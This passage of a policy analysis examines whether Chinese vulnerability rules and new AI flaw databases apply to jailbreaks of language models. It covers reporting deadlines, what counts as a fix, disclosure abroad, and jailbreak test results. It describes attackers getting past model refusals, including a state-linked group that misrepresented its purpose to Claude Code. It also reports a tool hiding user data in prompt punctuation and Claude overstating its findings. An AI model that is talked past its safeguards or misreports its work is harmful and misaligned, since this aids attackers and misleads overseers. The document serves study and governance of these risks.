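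Flaws that a model finds in other people's software are ordinary vulnerabilities. If a Chinese developer's model found an unknown vulnerability in a foreign web browser during testing, the developer could not normally show it to a foreign laboratory before publication as evidence of what the model can do.

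## What China already collects on flaws in AI products

MIIT opened a database for flaws in AI products, CAIVD, on 12 December 2025. It is part of the NVDB, the platform that receives the reports required by the 2021 regulations. Four months later the CNNVD, the vulnerability database of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), started its own AI database. Both MIIT and the MSS now collect information on AI flaws, but it is much less clear whether a developer must report a jailbreak to either.

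### MIIT's database

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, built CAIVD with guidance from the ministry's cybersecurity bureau. According to the launch announcement, carried by the financial news service 智通財經 (2025), CAICT will use the database to collect flaws in AI products, verify them and press providers to fix them. The announcement describes the wider system as one main database and five specialised ones, covering products including factory control systems, phone apps and connected vehicles.

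Much of this repeats what MIIT announced when the NVDB opened on 1 September 2021. IT之家's *工信部网络安全威胁和漏洞信息共享平台正式上线运行* (2021) reported that the platform would press "network product providers" to fix flaws in their own products. The CAIVD announcement describes the same plan for "AI product providers". MIIT therefore probably regards AI products as a kind of network product, which would remove one of the two main doubts about whether the regulations apply to them.

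The announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks or list the types of flaw that CAIVD accepts, so it is still unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. "AI product" could also mean a chatbot app or an agent rather than a model, so a developer that only publishes model weights could still argue that it doesn't supply an AI product.

There is also nothing in the announcement about whether reporting is compulsory, but opening a database can't by itself create a legal duty. Only providers have to report under the regulations and the NVDB's launch notice, and the same presumably applies to CAIVD.

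CAIVD could also accept flaws that nobody has to report. Thousands of jailbreaks in it would show that MIIT wants them, but not that the law requires developers to report them. A penalty for failing to report a jailbreak would be stronger evidence of a legal requirement, as would an official form that lists jailbreaks among the flaws a provider must report.

Voluntary reports could still lead to compulsory ones. For example, a student might send CAIVD a prompt that makes a Chinese company's chatbot app reveal other users' messages. Once CAICT had verified the flaw and contacted the company, the company would have two days to report it back to the same platform. That report could still add information, because the company knows which versions have the flaw and how many people use them.

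CAICT itself doubts that older methods suit AI. Its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), was published the month after CAIVD opened. The foreword describes AI risks as more complex and varied than those of traditional network and data security, with defences still exploratory, testing harder and traditional management mechanisms difficult to adapt. It is about AI safety in general, but the difficulty presumably applies to CAIVD too, because CAICT had just added AI to a vulnerability system designed for routers and phone apps.

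### The Ministry of State Security's database

The CNNVD's new database has a confusingly similar name, AIVD, short for the National AI Security Vulnerability Database. It began operating in April 2026, according to *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026), an announcement by Venustech, a Chinese security company that works with the database.

| | CAIVD | AIVD |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | December 2025 | April 2026 |
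| Part of | NVDB | CNNVD |
| Responsible body | MIIT, through CAICT | A bureau of the MSS |
| Duty to report under the 2021 regulations | Providers, if the flaw is a vulnerability in a network product | None |
| Known role of security companies | Not announced | Technical support units submit and verify flaws |

Companies help the AIVD much as they help its parent. On 22 September 2026, at a conference on vulnerabilities in Chongqing, the organisers announced the first group of "technical support units" for the AIVD. Chongqing Daily's *如何应对人工智能安全漏洞 院士专家来渝论道* (2026) confirms the announcement and reports attendance of more than 1,600. The conference also had a separate forum on research into AI vulnerabilities and their governance.

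Venustech, one of the support units, says it submits, verifies and analyses flaws for the AIVD, makes routine assessments and helps with emergencies. It also received an award for its work on AI vulnerabilities during 2026, so companies were evidently doing this work before the conference. Venustech is advertising itself, though, and it gives no number of flaws and mentions no quota like the one the CNNVD sets for its own support units.

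Venustech has also reported flaws to Microsoft, and the 2021 regulations let a company report a flaw to both a state database and a foreign provider. For the foreign provider, it matters most whether it receives the report before the database does.

In July 2026, the CNNVD also launched an AI Security Vulnerability Governance Alliance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态* (2026), which reads like a press release, reports that members must promise to follow the alliance's norms for finding, reporting, handling and disclosing flaws. Venustech also joined and expects to help write the alliance's standards. Representatives of several members talked about sharing vulnerability databases and holding joint attack and defence exercises.

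The alliance could affect the reporting of jailbreaks sooner than any change in the law. If its norms included reporting a jailbreak to the AIVD before publishing it, members would have a reason to do so even if jailbreaks aren't vulnerabilities under the 2021 regulations. A company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse. But ITBear doesn't set out the norms, so it's too early to assume that they cover jailbreaks or require members to inform the state first.

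MIIT and the MSS now have overlapping projects for AI flaws, as they do for ordinary software. Cary and Del Rosso thought the agencies were fighting over jurisdiction after 2021, and the two AI databases seem to continue that dispute. MIIT can legally require providers to report some flaws in their own products, while the MSS relies on voluntary reports. The MSS's arrangement may matter more to a foreign company whose model has a flaw, because a security company can submit flaws in anyone's products to the AIVD.

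### What the databases have published

On 2 April 2026 the CNNVD issued a bulletin about a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) links the bulletin to official worries about OpenClaw, the agent framework in which Qihoo 360 also claims to have found flaws. Ten days is too short to show a trend. Recorded flaws can also jump because more people are looking for them, which is likely when a program has become popular and AI tools can search it for bugs.

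One of CNNVD's later records on OpenClaw, *OpenClaw 安全漏洞* (2026), dated 9 April, shows the kind of flaw involved. It concerns webhooks, which are addresses where a program accepts automatic messages from other services. OpenClaw verifies these messages and is supposed to limit how often a sender can try. In versions before 2026.3.25, an attacker could get around the limit and presumably keep guessing. The flaw is in ordinary code and would be just as serious without a language model behind it. Version 2026.3.25 fixes it, and if the version number is a date, as it appears to be, the fix came out about two weeks before the record.

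MIIT's most prominent AI warning so far concerns Anthropic's Claude Code. On 8 July 2026 the NVDB warned that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send information about a user's region and identity to remote servers without consent. According to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, the NVDB advised organisations to uninstall or upgrade those versions and to monitor programming tools' connections to outside servers.

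HK01's *中國工信部稱AI編程工具Claude模型存在安全後門隱患 危害嚴重* explains how the mechanism worked:

1. If the user had turned on a proxy, a server that relays internet traffic, Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi.
2. It compared the proxy's address with a built-in list of Chinese domains and AI laboratories.
3. It recorded the result in small changes to the punctuation of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the tool sends to the model. For example, it could replace the hyphens in a date with slashes.
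4. The altered text went to Anthropic with the user's normal requests, and nothing on the screen revealed this.

The head of Claude Code acknowledged the mechanism and described it as an experiment, begun in March, to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). He said the team had found a better method and would remove the code.

The warning was about what the tool collected and transmitted. The message travelled in text that a model reads, but nobody had tricked the model into doing anything. "Backdoor" here means a hidden function that the program's maker put there on purpose, rather than a backdoor planted in a model through its training data.

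The case is weak evidence of how MIIT interprets "vulnerability". Global Times uses that word in English, but according to HK01, the notice uses 隐患 (hidden danger) rather than 漏洞 (vulnerability), the term in the 2021 regulations. MIIT can warn the public about a danger without deciding that it is a vulnerability the product's provider had to report.

The case also does not show the compulsory system at work. A developer had published the problem on Reddit on 30 June after taking version 2.1.196 apart, although Global Times writes that the NVDB "detected" it. The official notice came eight days later, when users could already upgrade to a version without the code. Alibaba had also decided before the NVDB's warning to ban Claude Code from its offices from 10 July.

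The OpenClaw record and the Claude Code warning both concern software, but the databases may still contain jailbreaks. Developers can often only reduce a jailbreak's success rate, so a database that waited for a remedy before publishing, as the 2021 regulations generally require, could collect jailbreaks for years without publishing any. The public entries are therefore a reasonable guide only to flaws that have fixes.

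### New commitments under the old regulations

MIIT does not appear to have revised the 2021 regulations since CAIVD opened, but it has organised the industry around them. IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that the NVDB and 17 other flaw-collection platforms signed a self-discipline pact on 10 November 2026. The pact's 18 articles cover how platforms register and manage their users, and how they collect, assess, handle and publish flaws.

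The signatories include platforms belonging to 360, Venustech and Alibaba Cloud, which MIIT suspended as a partner over Log4j in 2021. The CNNVD isn't on the list. The pact concerns flaws in network products generally, and IT之家 mentions no provision on AI. The pact could still affect AI researchers, since anyone who reports a flaw in an agent to one of these platforms will have to follow that platform's rules on publication.

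### Reporting duties in other rules

The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added a provision on AI, Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It doesn't require companies to report anything. MIIT or the Cyberspace Administration could cite it as a basis for a future reporting rule, but until one of them does, the article adds little to the law's general duty to report vulnerabilities.

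The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services come closer. Seven agencies issued them in 2023, including the three behind the 2021 regulations. Article 14 requires a provider to report to the authorities in two situations:

- The provider discovers illegal content. It must promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further.
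- The provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities. It must act against the user, for instance by restricting the account, and keep records.

A successful jailbreak can lead to either situation. Suppose a teenager asks a tutoring chatbot to explain in a poem how to make explosives, the chatbot does so, and the company notices this in its logs. The company would probably have to train the model to resist the trick and report the case, whether or not a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

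However, the duty depends on what the model wrote or what the user did with it. Article 14 doesn't require the report to include the prompt, so the company could describe the forbidden text and leave out the technique that produced it. That might satisfy a regulator interested in content, but it wouldn't help another developer whose model has the same weakness. The article also sets no deadline in days and doesn't require the company to send the report to the NVDB.

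The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so Article 14 would not have required a report if the company's own testers had found the poem trick a week before launch. It also does not require reports on flaws in a model that a company uses only internally.

Regulators learn something about a model's refusals before launch because many public services need a security assessment. In 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that tells providers to test the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them, so it can answer 15 out of 300 and still pass. The questions are not necessarily jailbreaks, but a regulator that accepts 15 failures is unlikely to think that each one needs its own report within two days. This is another reason to doubt that the 2021 regulations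 cover every failure to refuse.

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers a broader range of risks. Its first version, from 2024, lists weaknesses in models and algorithms, including attacks with manipulated inputs, alongside risks from data and computer systems. It also calls for developers and service providers to help establish a mechanism for reporting and sharing information about risks and threats. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Both versions are guidance, so ignoring them does not in itself break the law. They show that Chinese officials and standards writers were thinking about flaws in models, as well as in the code around them, before CAIVD opened.

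TC260 has also issued guidelines on responding to security incidents in generative AI services. An incident report describes something that has already happened, whereas someone can file a flaw report about a weakness before it has hurt anybody. A tester who discovers the poem trick has found a flaw, but perhaps no incident has occurred. If an employee accidentally publishes customers' chats, that is an incident even though the model worked correctly. Article 14 of the generative AI measures combines elements of both kinds of report. A harmful output or use triggers the report, but the provider may have to repair the model as if someone had reported a flaw.

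None of these rules clearly covers the case that worries many AI safety researchers most, in which a developer finds a dangerous capability in a model it hasn't released. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, has described the regulation of frontier AI as relying on researchers' ethics and on timely reporting to the government. That is plausibly what officials expect, and a laboratory that depends on the government's goodwill might well report an alarming test result without checking whether a rule required it. But such an expectation leaves unclear which ministry the laboratory should contact, how much it should disclose and what the ministry may do with the information.

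## How two-day reporting and publication after a fix would work for jailbreaks

The 2021 regulations probably don't cover jailbreaks, but MIIT could decide that they do without amending them. Suppose it did, and also ruled that a chatbot app is a network product. Lin, a hypothetical graduate student in Shanghai, finds a prompt that gets a Chinese company's chatbot to answer most of the requests it should refuse, on subjects from explosives to malware. The model runs on the company's own servers. Lin emails the prompt to the company.

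If Lin had found a flaw in a router, the next steps would be fairly clear. The company would check the flaw, report it to MIIT within two days and release a fix, and then she could publish. With a jailbreak, each step requires a decision that the regulations leave open.

### The company's first two days

The two-day reporting period presumably starts when the company receives Lin's email. Without the email, it would be harder to say when the company knew. Other users may have typed the same prompt weeks earlier. If an automatic filter flagged one of their chats in February and no employee read it, it would be unclear whether the company discovered the jailbreak then or only when Lin wrote.

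Developers also use automated searches to find jailbreaks. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks this way, equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years. The search continues while the model is in use, so a Chinese developer that did the same could face new two-day deadlines every day.

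Article 7 concerns flaws in products a company has provided, so it wouldn't cover a jailbreak found before the model is released. But the company would already know about the jailbreak on launch day, so the two days for reporting it would presumably start then.

The report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics. A router company can name the faulty component without including code that exploits it. A jailbreak is harder to describe without revealing the attack, because the prompt is often the whole attack. If an AI company leaves the prompt out, MIIT can't easily check the report, but including it gives MIIT something that anyone with access to the chatbot can use at once.

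### One flaw or several hundred

Someone also has to decide how many flaws Lin has found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the American non-profit FAR.AI, describes a test that shows how fast the number can grow. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cyberattacks. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models.

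Ten jailbreak building blocks can be combined three at a time in 120 ways. If every combination that works is a separate flaw, a company could have to file dozens of reports after an afternoon of testing. MIIT could instead count each building block as a flaw, which would mean at most ten reports. It could also decide that the underlying flaw is the model's general vulnerability to jailbreaks, which the company would report once.

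This choice also affects the exposure window, the time between the report and the fix. Suppose the company blocks Lin's prompt on day 9, and on day 10 she gets a reworded version through. If the new wording counts as a new flaw, the first window lasted seven days and a second opens when she reports it, but if it counts as the same flaw, the first window is still open because the company never fixed it. Narrow counting would therefore give MIIT many reports with short windows, while broad counting would give it a few reports with windows that may never close.

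### What would count as a fix

A company that hosts its own model can train it to refuse the jailbreak prompt, suspend accounts that use the prompt, or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It can also stop every jailbreak by switching the model off, as one developer had to do in June 2026.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the suspension of its model Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government heard about this and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, the government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned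 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. This seems a good result for a jailbreak, but a router company wouldn't say it had fixed a flaw if its patch still let in one intruder in a hundred. If 1% of attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a company that watches its logs may notice someone who keeps failing.

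Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In an earlier statement that June, it said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for that monitoring. By this standard, a fix would raise the attacker's costs. MIIT would have to decide how large an increase counts as a fix, and a simple threshold would be easy to game. For example, under FAR.AI's definition, a prompt that works on 80% of harmful requests is no longer universal if a filter reduces that to 70%.

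### When Lin could publish

In the machine translation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, Article 9 forbids Lin to publish before the provider has made "repair measures" available. If only a complete repair counts, she may never be allowed to publish. The exposure window's length depends on the date of the fix, so without a fix it would have no end. A rule that delays publication until users are safe would then become a permanent ban. The drafters were writing about ordinary software and had no obvious reason to want that.

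However, the article requires measures, and a filter is one. Article 9(5) requires a researcher to publish either repairs or preventive measures along with a flaw. The national standard on managing vulnerabilities also lets a provider give users temporary advice when it has no patch. On this reading, Lin could publish as soon as the company's filter was working.

The wording of Article 9(5) can also count against the researcher. It refers to "repair or preventive measures" (修补或者防范措施), while the clause on timing refers only to "repair measures" (修补措施). The 2019 draft would have let researchers publish after a patch or other preventive measure, so the final text may be narrower on purpose. But one missing word is weak evidence of that, especially since the drafters probably weren't thinking of chatbots in 2021. MIIT would probably accept a filter as a repair measure, because otherwise no Chinese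 researcher could openly discuss any jailbreak without going through the ministries.

Even then, the company would control the timing. Lin can't see its servers, so if her prompt fails, she can't tell whether the company blocked it or the model just answered differently that time. A company that wants to avoid publicity can tell her it is still working on a fix. She could ask to publish early, but that requires talks with the company and an assessment by two ministries, and the regulations set no deadline for the assessment.

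A separate rule bans publishing details of flaws in systems that operators are using. This ban has no end date and could be a bigger obstacle. If MIIT regarded the hosted chatbot as a system the company operates, Lin might not be allowed to publish the details even after the company had completely fixed the flaw.

### The same jailbreak in a model anyone can download

Suppose the company also publishes the model's weights, and a firm in Chengdu fine-tunes them (trains them a little further) to make a tutoring app. Lin's prompt works on the app too, so she writes to the Chengdu firm. The firm must report the flaw in its app to MIIT within two days and immediately notify the provider of any faulty upstream component.

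The firm can test whether the fault is upstream by trying the prompt on the original weights. If the prompt works equally well there, the fault is probably upstream. If it works only on the app, the extra training probably weakened the refusals. But the prompt might work on 30% of harmful requests in the original and 80% in the app, and then each company could reasonably blame the other.

The chain is longer if the first company built its model from an American developer's weights, because that developer is also upstream and the company must notify it. If the company instead trained its model on the answers of somebody else's chatbot, the model may have picked up the same weakness without using any component of the chatbot, and Article 7 does not seem to cover that case.

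A flaw in shared weights can lead to many reports, as a flaw in a shared software component can. If 200 Chinese products contained the model and Lin's prompt worked on all of them, MIIT could receive 201 reports of it, including one from the model's original developer. That developer would also have to warn affected users who needed to install an update. It may not know who downloaded the weights, so it might have to post a public notice, which attackers would also read.

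Jailbreaks are much harder to fix in open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that they can't be patched, because the developer no longer hosts the weights. Anyone who runs the model can turn off the monitoring around it, and can use basic techniques to remove the refusals it learned in training with few resources.

The developer can still release corrected weights, much as a router company releases new firmware, though old versions of both remain in circulation. A hospital wants its routers patched because an attacker would harm the hospital, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon prefers the old weights and can keep them indefinitely.

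Such a person can remove the refusals altogether for little money, so they hardly need Lin's prompt, and keeping her silent does little to stop them. Her silence may help protect the tutoring app, whose users can only type into a chat box, but most of that benefit is gone once the Chengdu firm has put a filter in front of its model. The other products may still have no filter, and Article 9 doesn't say whether Lin must wait for all 200 providers.

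As a more fundamental remedy, the institute mentions removing certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous subject. It calls the evidence early and says the method's precision and effectiveness are still unclear. This remedy would also come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

### How hard jailbreaks are to find and block

The institute worked with the leading developers and tested systems by posing as an attacker. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Two of the tests used requests about biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours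 and required a new jailbreak.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives figures for two tests of Anthropic's defences. The Decoder reports on the institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table lists these results alongside FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

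| Tester | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Anthropic, January 2026 | Anthropic's defences | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, but some narrower ones |
| AI Security Institute, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in six hours |
| AI Security Institute, by June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer agent tasks within days |
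| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated cost above $14,000 |

These results aren't directly comparable, since an expert's hours and the cost of running an automated search are different measures. The institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't seem to have been universal, because Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one for that model. Still, the table doesn't seem to show steady progress. CNAS attributes the setback after January to a stronger automated method that the institute developed in February.

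A clean test result can also be short-lived. FAR.AI published its leaderboard on 29 July. Five days later, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Sol was one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, had warned that its result wasn't a certificate of safety.

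How far jailbreaks transfer between models is less clear. CERT/CC has described two that affected several companies' services. But FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models, and attacks that succeeded hundreds of times on the two weaker models never succeeded on the two stronger ones. A jailbreak from a poorly defended model may therefore be useless against a well-defended one. The share of prompts that worked on both weaker models would measure transfer more directly.

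The length of the exposure window depends mostly on how long developers take to block a jailbreak, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. With Fable 5, 18 days passed between the government's order and its withdrawal. If a Chinese company took 18 days from learning of a jailbreak to blocking it, MIIT would have the report for 16 days before the fix. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's test, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

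Google says problems of this kind require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The two sides may be talking about different problems, since a company can probably block a known technique in days or weeks and still need years to make its models resist techniques nobody has tried yet.

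### Reasons to tell the state early

A government that hears about a jailbreak early could warn other developers without anyone's consent. Lin's prompt might work on five companies' chatbots, but she has tested only one. The company she told has little reason to help its competitors. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers who join OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks sign confidentiality agreements that don't clearly allow them to warn a second developer.

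But the regulations don't require MIIT to warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. The only warnings they require go from provider to provider or from provider to user, and the developers of two chatbots that share no component wouldn't have to warn each other. For mandatory reporting to help these other developers, China would need a further rule requiring MIIT to warn them.

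A ministry could also spot patterns across developers. Five developers may each dismiss one odd series of chats, while an official with all five reports would realise that someone was working through the whole industry. This is probably the best argument for a central body of some kind, but spotting such patterns doesn't require developers to report every prompt within two days. CNAS proposes monthly meetings at which American agencies and developers would compare how attack and defence are progressing, and developers could do much of that with descriptions and statistics.

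The third advantage is that a government can act when a company won't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports partly because they fear being sued, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff. A regulator can demand an answer. Government action can also be forceful, as it was in the Fable 5 case. According to CNAS, the US government issued its order after Anthropic had failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access.

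The Chinese rules are an odd fit for this purpose, because they require the provider to make the report. A company that doesn't open Lin's email won't report the jailbreak to MIIT either, unless it fears a penalty. The regulations encourage Lin to report the jailbreak to MIIT's AI database herself, but don't require it. Voluntary reporting would therefore help more than the two-day deadline when a company doesn't respond.

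Forceful action also depends on judging the danger correctly. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an incentive to play the incident down, because its safeguards were under suspicion. The administration had described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS wrote in late June that the severity was still in dispute. The public lost access to a widely used model for 19 days because of the jailbreak.

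### Volume, triage and the stockpile

Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing the single jailbreak at issue in the disagreement over Fable 5. A ministry that received hundreds of jailbreak reports would need some way to sort them.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with industry partners. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score four things:

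- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion gets the lowest rating. Assessors may raise the final rating, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

The first score can't be determined from the prompt alone, because it depends on what other tools can do at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4j flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. To rate Lin's prompt, MIIT would have to run the same requests on other models. It would also need chemists or security specialists to judge the answers because, as the AI Security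 Institute points out, a model's willingness to answer doesn't mean that the answer is accurate.

Supporters of state reporting could reply that software regulators face the same difficulty and manage with rough categories. A ministry could accept a short first report and ask for the prompt only in serious cases. It might also rate severity more honestly than the companies do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers rate jailbreaks of their own models by unpublished criteria and have an incentive to understate their severity. But this would require a severity threshold, which Article 7 lacks, and probably a new kind of report.

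Another problem is that reports would accumulate if they stayed open. For ordinary software, the number of unfixed flaws the state holds levels off as companies release fixes. If developers never fully fix jailbreaks, the number keeps growing, and ten reports a day would add up to 3,650 after a year. Many of these jailbreaks would stop working as companies retired old models or improved their filters, but those for open-weight models would keep working for as long as people ran the old copies.

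A database like that would be worth stealing because it would consist largely of finished attacks, whereas someone who steals a description of a software flaw usually still has to write the exploit. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak the lowest score for availability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and the highest if it is public, so a leak of the database would raise the danger of every jailbreak in it.

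The harm from a theft of MIIT's stored jailbreak prompts would depend on the model. For a system like Grok 4.5, a thief could instead spend $58 to find a jailbreak. Theft would matter more for well-defended models, where a single universal jailbreak may take experts weeks to develop. MIIT could reduce the risk by storing the prompts separately or deleting them after checking, although a database without prompts would be less useful for warning other developers.

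### What an intelligence service would gain

Cary and Del Rosso compare software vulnerabilities to raspberries because they "go bad fast" once companies patch their products. A jailbreak of a hosted model can stop working even sooner, since the developer can add a filter without waiting for anyone to install it.

The best-known case of suspected state hackers getting round a model's refusals didn't involve a vulnerability database. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got round Claude's refusals by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, and Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90% of it. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

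Some outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces others would need to check it, and the share of work done by the model is hard to define, let alone verify. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work. The company has an interest in showing both that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them. It is easier to believe that hackers used a commercial model for much of the routine labour of an intrusion than to believe the exact percentage.

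If the account is broadly right, a jailbreak can save an intelligence service a lot of skilled work. But a serious drawback is that the hackers' instructions went through Anthropic's servers, where the company noticed them, investigated and closed the accounts. Exploiting a zero-day doesn't normally give the product's maker a record of the operation.

An agency can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where it can remove the refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak. A jailbreak of a hosted model is therefore worth having only if that model can do something that downloadable ones can't. In the Fable 5 case it apparently couldn't, since the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration included the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A jailbreak that released the full abilities of the strongest hosted models would be worth having, but MIIT is unlikely to receive one through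 compulsory reports unless the foreign developer also supplies the Chinese market or the same prompt works on a Chinese product.

The compulsory reports would mostly concern Chinese models, so they would be more useful to an intelligence service that wanted to attack the people who use those models. Suppose a foreign bank builds a customer service agent on the weights from Lin's case and lets it look up accounts. Lin's prompt might get the agent to reveal another customer's details. If the developer and MIIT know about the prompt but the bank doesn't, the agent stays exposed until someone warns the bank. The bank's main protection is the developer's duty to tell affected users, which works only if the developer publishes a warning or knows that the bank uses its model.

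## What limits on sharing flaws abroad would mean for safety research

Lin, the hypothetical student in Shanghai, may want help from people outside China. Article 9(7) of the 2021 regulations bars her from giving unpublished vulnerability information to anyone overseas except network product providers. Garrigues notes that the regulations cover individuals who look for flaws as well as companies, so the ban applies to Lin even if she works alone. The ban and the two-day reporting duty probably don't cover jailbreaks today, for the same reasons. If MIIT decided that both did, what the rules required of Lin would depend on whose model had the flaw and whom she wanted to tell.

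### Telling the developer of a foreign model

Suppose Lin finds a prompt that gets Anthropic's model Claude to explain how to make a nerve agent. She may send Anthropic the prompt and everything else it needs to reproduce the problem, without informing MIIT. If Anthropic doesn't supply the Chinese market, it has no duty to report to MIIT either, so it could block the prompt without any Chinese official hearing about it.

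A hosted model may not be a "network product", in which case Anthropic might not be a "network product provider". That shouldn't put Lin at risk, because the jailbreak then wouldn't be a flaw in a network product and the ban wouldn't apply.

Article 9(7) also doesn't restrict what Anthropic does with the prompt afterwards, so the company could show it to the UK AI Security Institute or warn a competitor. The exception for providers therefore lets more information out of China than it seems to, as long as the developer is willing to pass it on, which Lin can't force it to do. If she joined a bounty programme with the kind of confidentiality agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, she might not be able to warn a second developer, even though Chinese law would let her.

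Publication is a bigger problem, because the rule that researchers must wait for a remedy has no exception for foreign products. A slow American developer could delay Lin's publication for as long as a slow Chinese one could. She also might not want to draw attention to herself. Anthropic tries to stop unauthorised resale of its models, and a student who reached Claude through a reseller could worry that she would lose her account if she reported a flaw.

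### Telling co-authors, evaluators and safety institutes

Lin would have much more trouble working with a co-author in Toronto. Until the prompt was public, Lin couldn't send it to her or put it in a shared document or code repository, and she probably couldn't read it aloud on a call.

The rule would also complicate peer review. A researcher who submits a paper to a foreign conference sends it in confidence to organisers and reviewers, most of whom are overseas and don't make the product. If the paper contained an unpublished jailbreak, submitting it would break the rule. Lin could post the paper publicly first, but only once the developer had a remedy. That delay is tolerable if a company blocks the jailbreak in two or three weeks, but it might never end for a model whose weights anyone can download.

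Much of the collaboration would continue. Lin could still tell her co-author how she grades answers, share a list of test questions or send code for training a model to refuse. It is less clear whether she could share a bare result, such as "this model answers 80% of chemistry requests after a jailbreak", which shows that a weakness exists but not how to exploit it. A message that a named router has an unfixed login flaw would probably count as vulnerability information even if it didn't say where the flaw was, and a cautious university lawyer might treat the 80% figure the same way.

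The restriction applies only to flaws sent out of China, so the co-author in Toronto may send Lin any jailbreak. They could keep the project lawful by looking for attacks in Toronto and working on defences in Shanghai, but then nobody abroad could check an attack that Lin found herself.

An evaluator or a safety institute would also mostly help Lin by checking her finding. A model can answer a forbidden question but get the chemistry wrong, and an institute with specialists could tell her whether Claude's nerve agent instructions would work. That affects how urgently anyone needs to act. Under Article 9(7), she couldn't ask a foreign institute until after publication, when the answer would be less useful. She could ask chemists in China, or ask Anthropic to consult the institute for her.

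### When a foreign researcher tells a Chinese developer

The regulations put no duty on an evaluator in London who finds a jailbreak in DeepSeek's chatbot app. But if she emails DeepSeek about it, and the jailbreak counts as a product vulnerability, DeepSeek has to report it to MIIT within two days, so telling the company in effect means telling the ministry.

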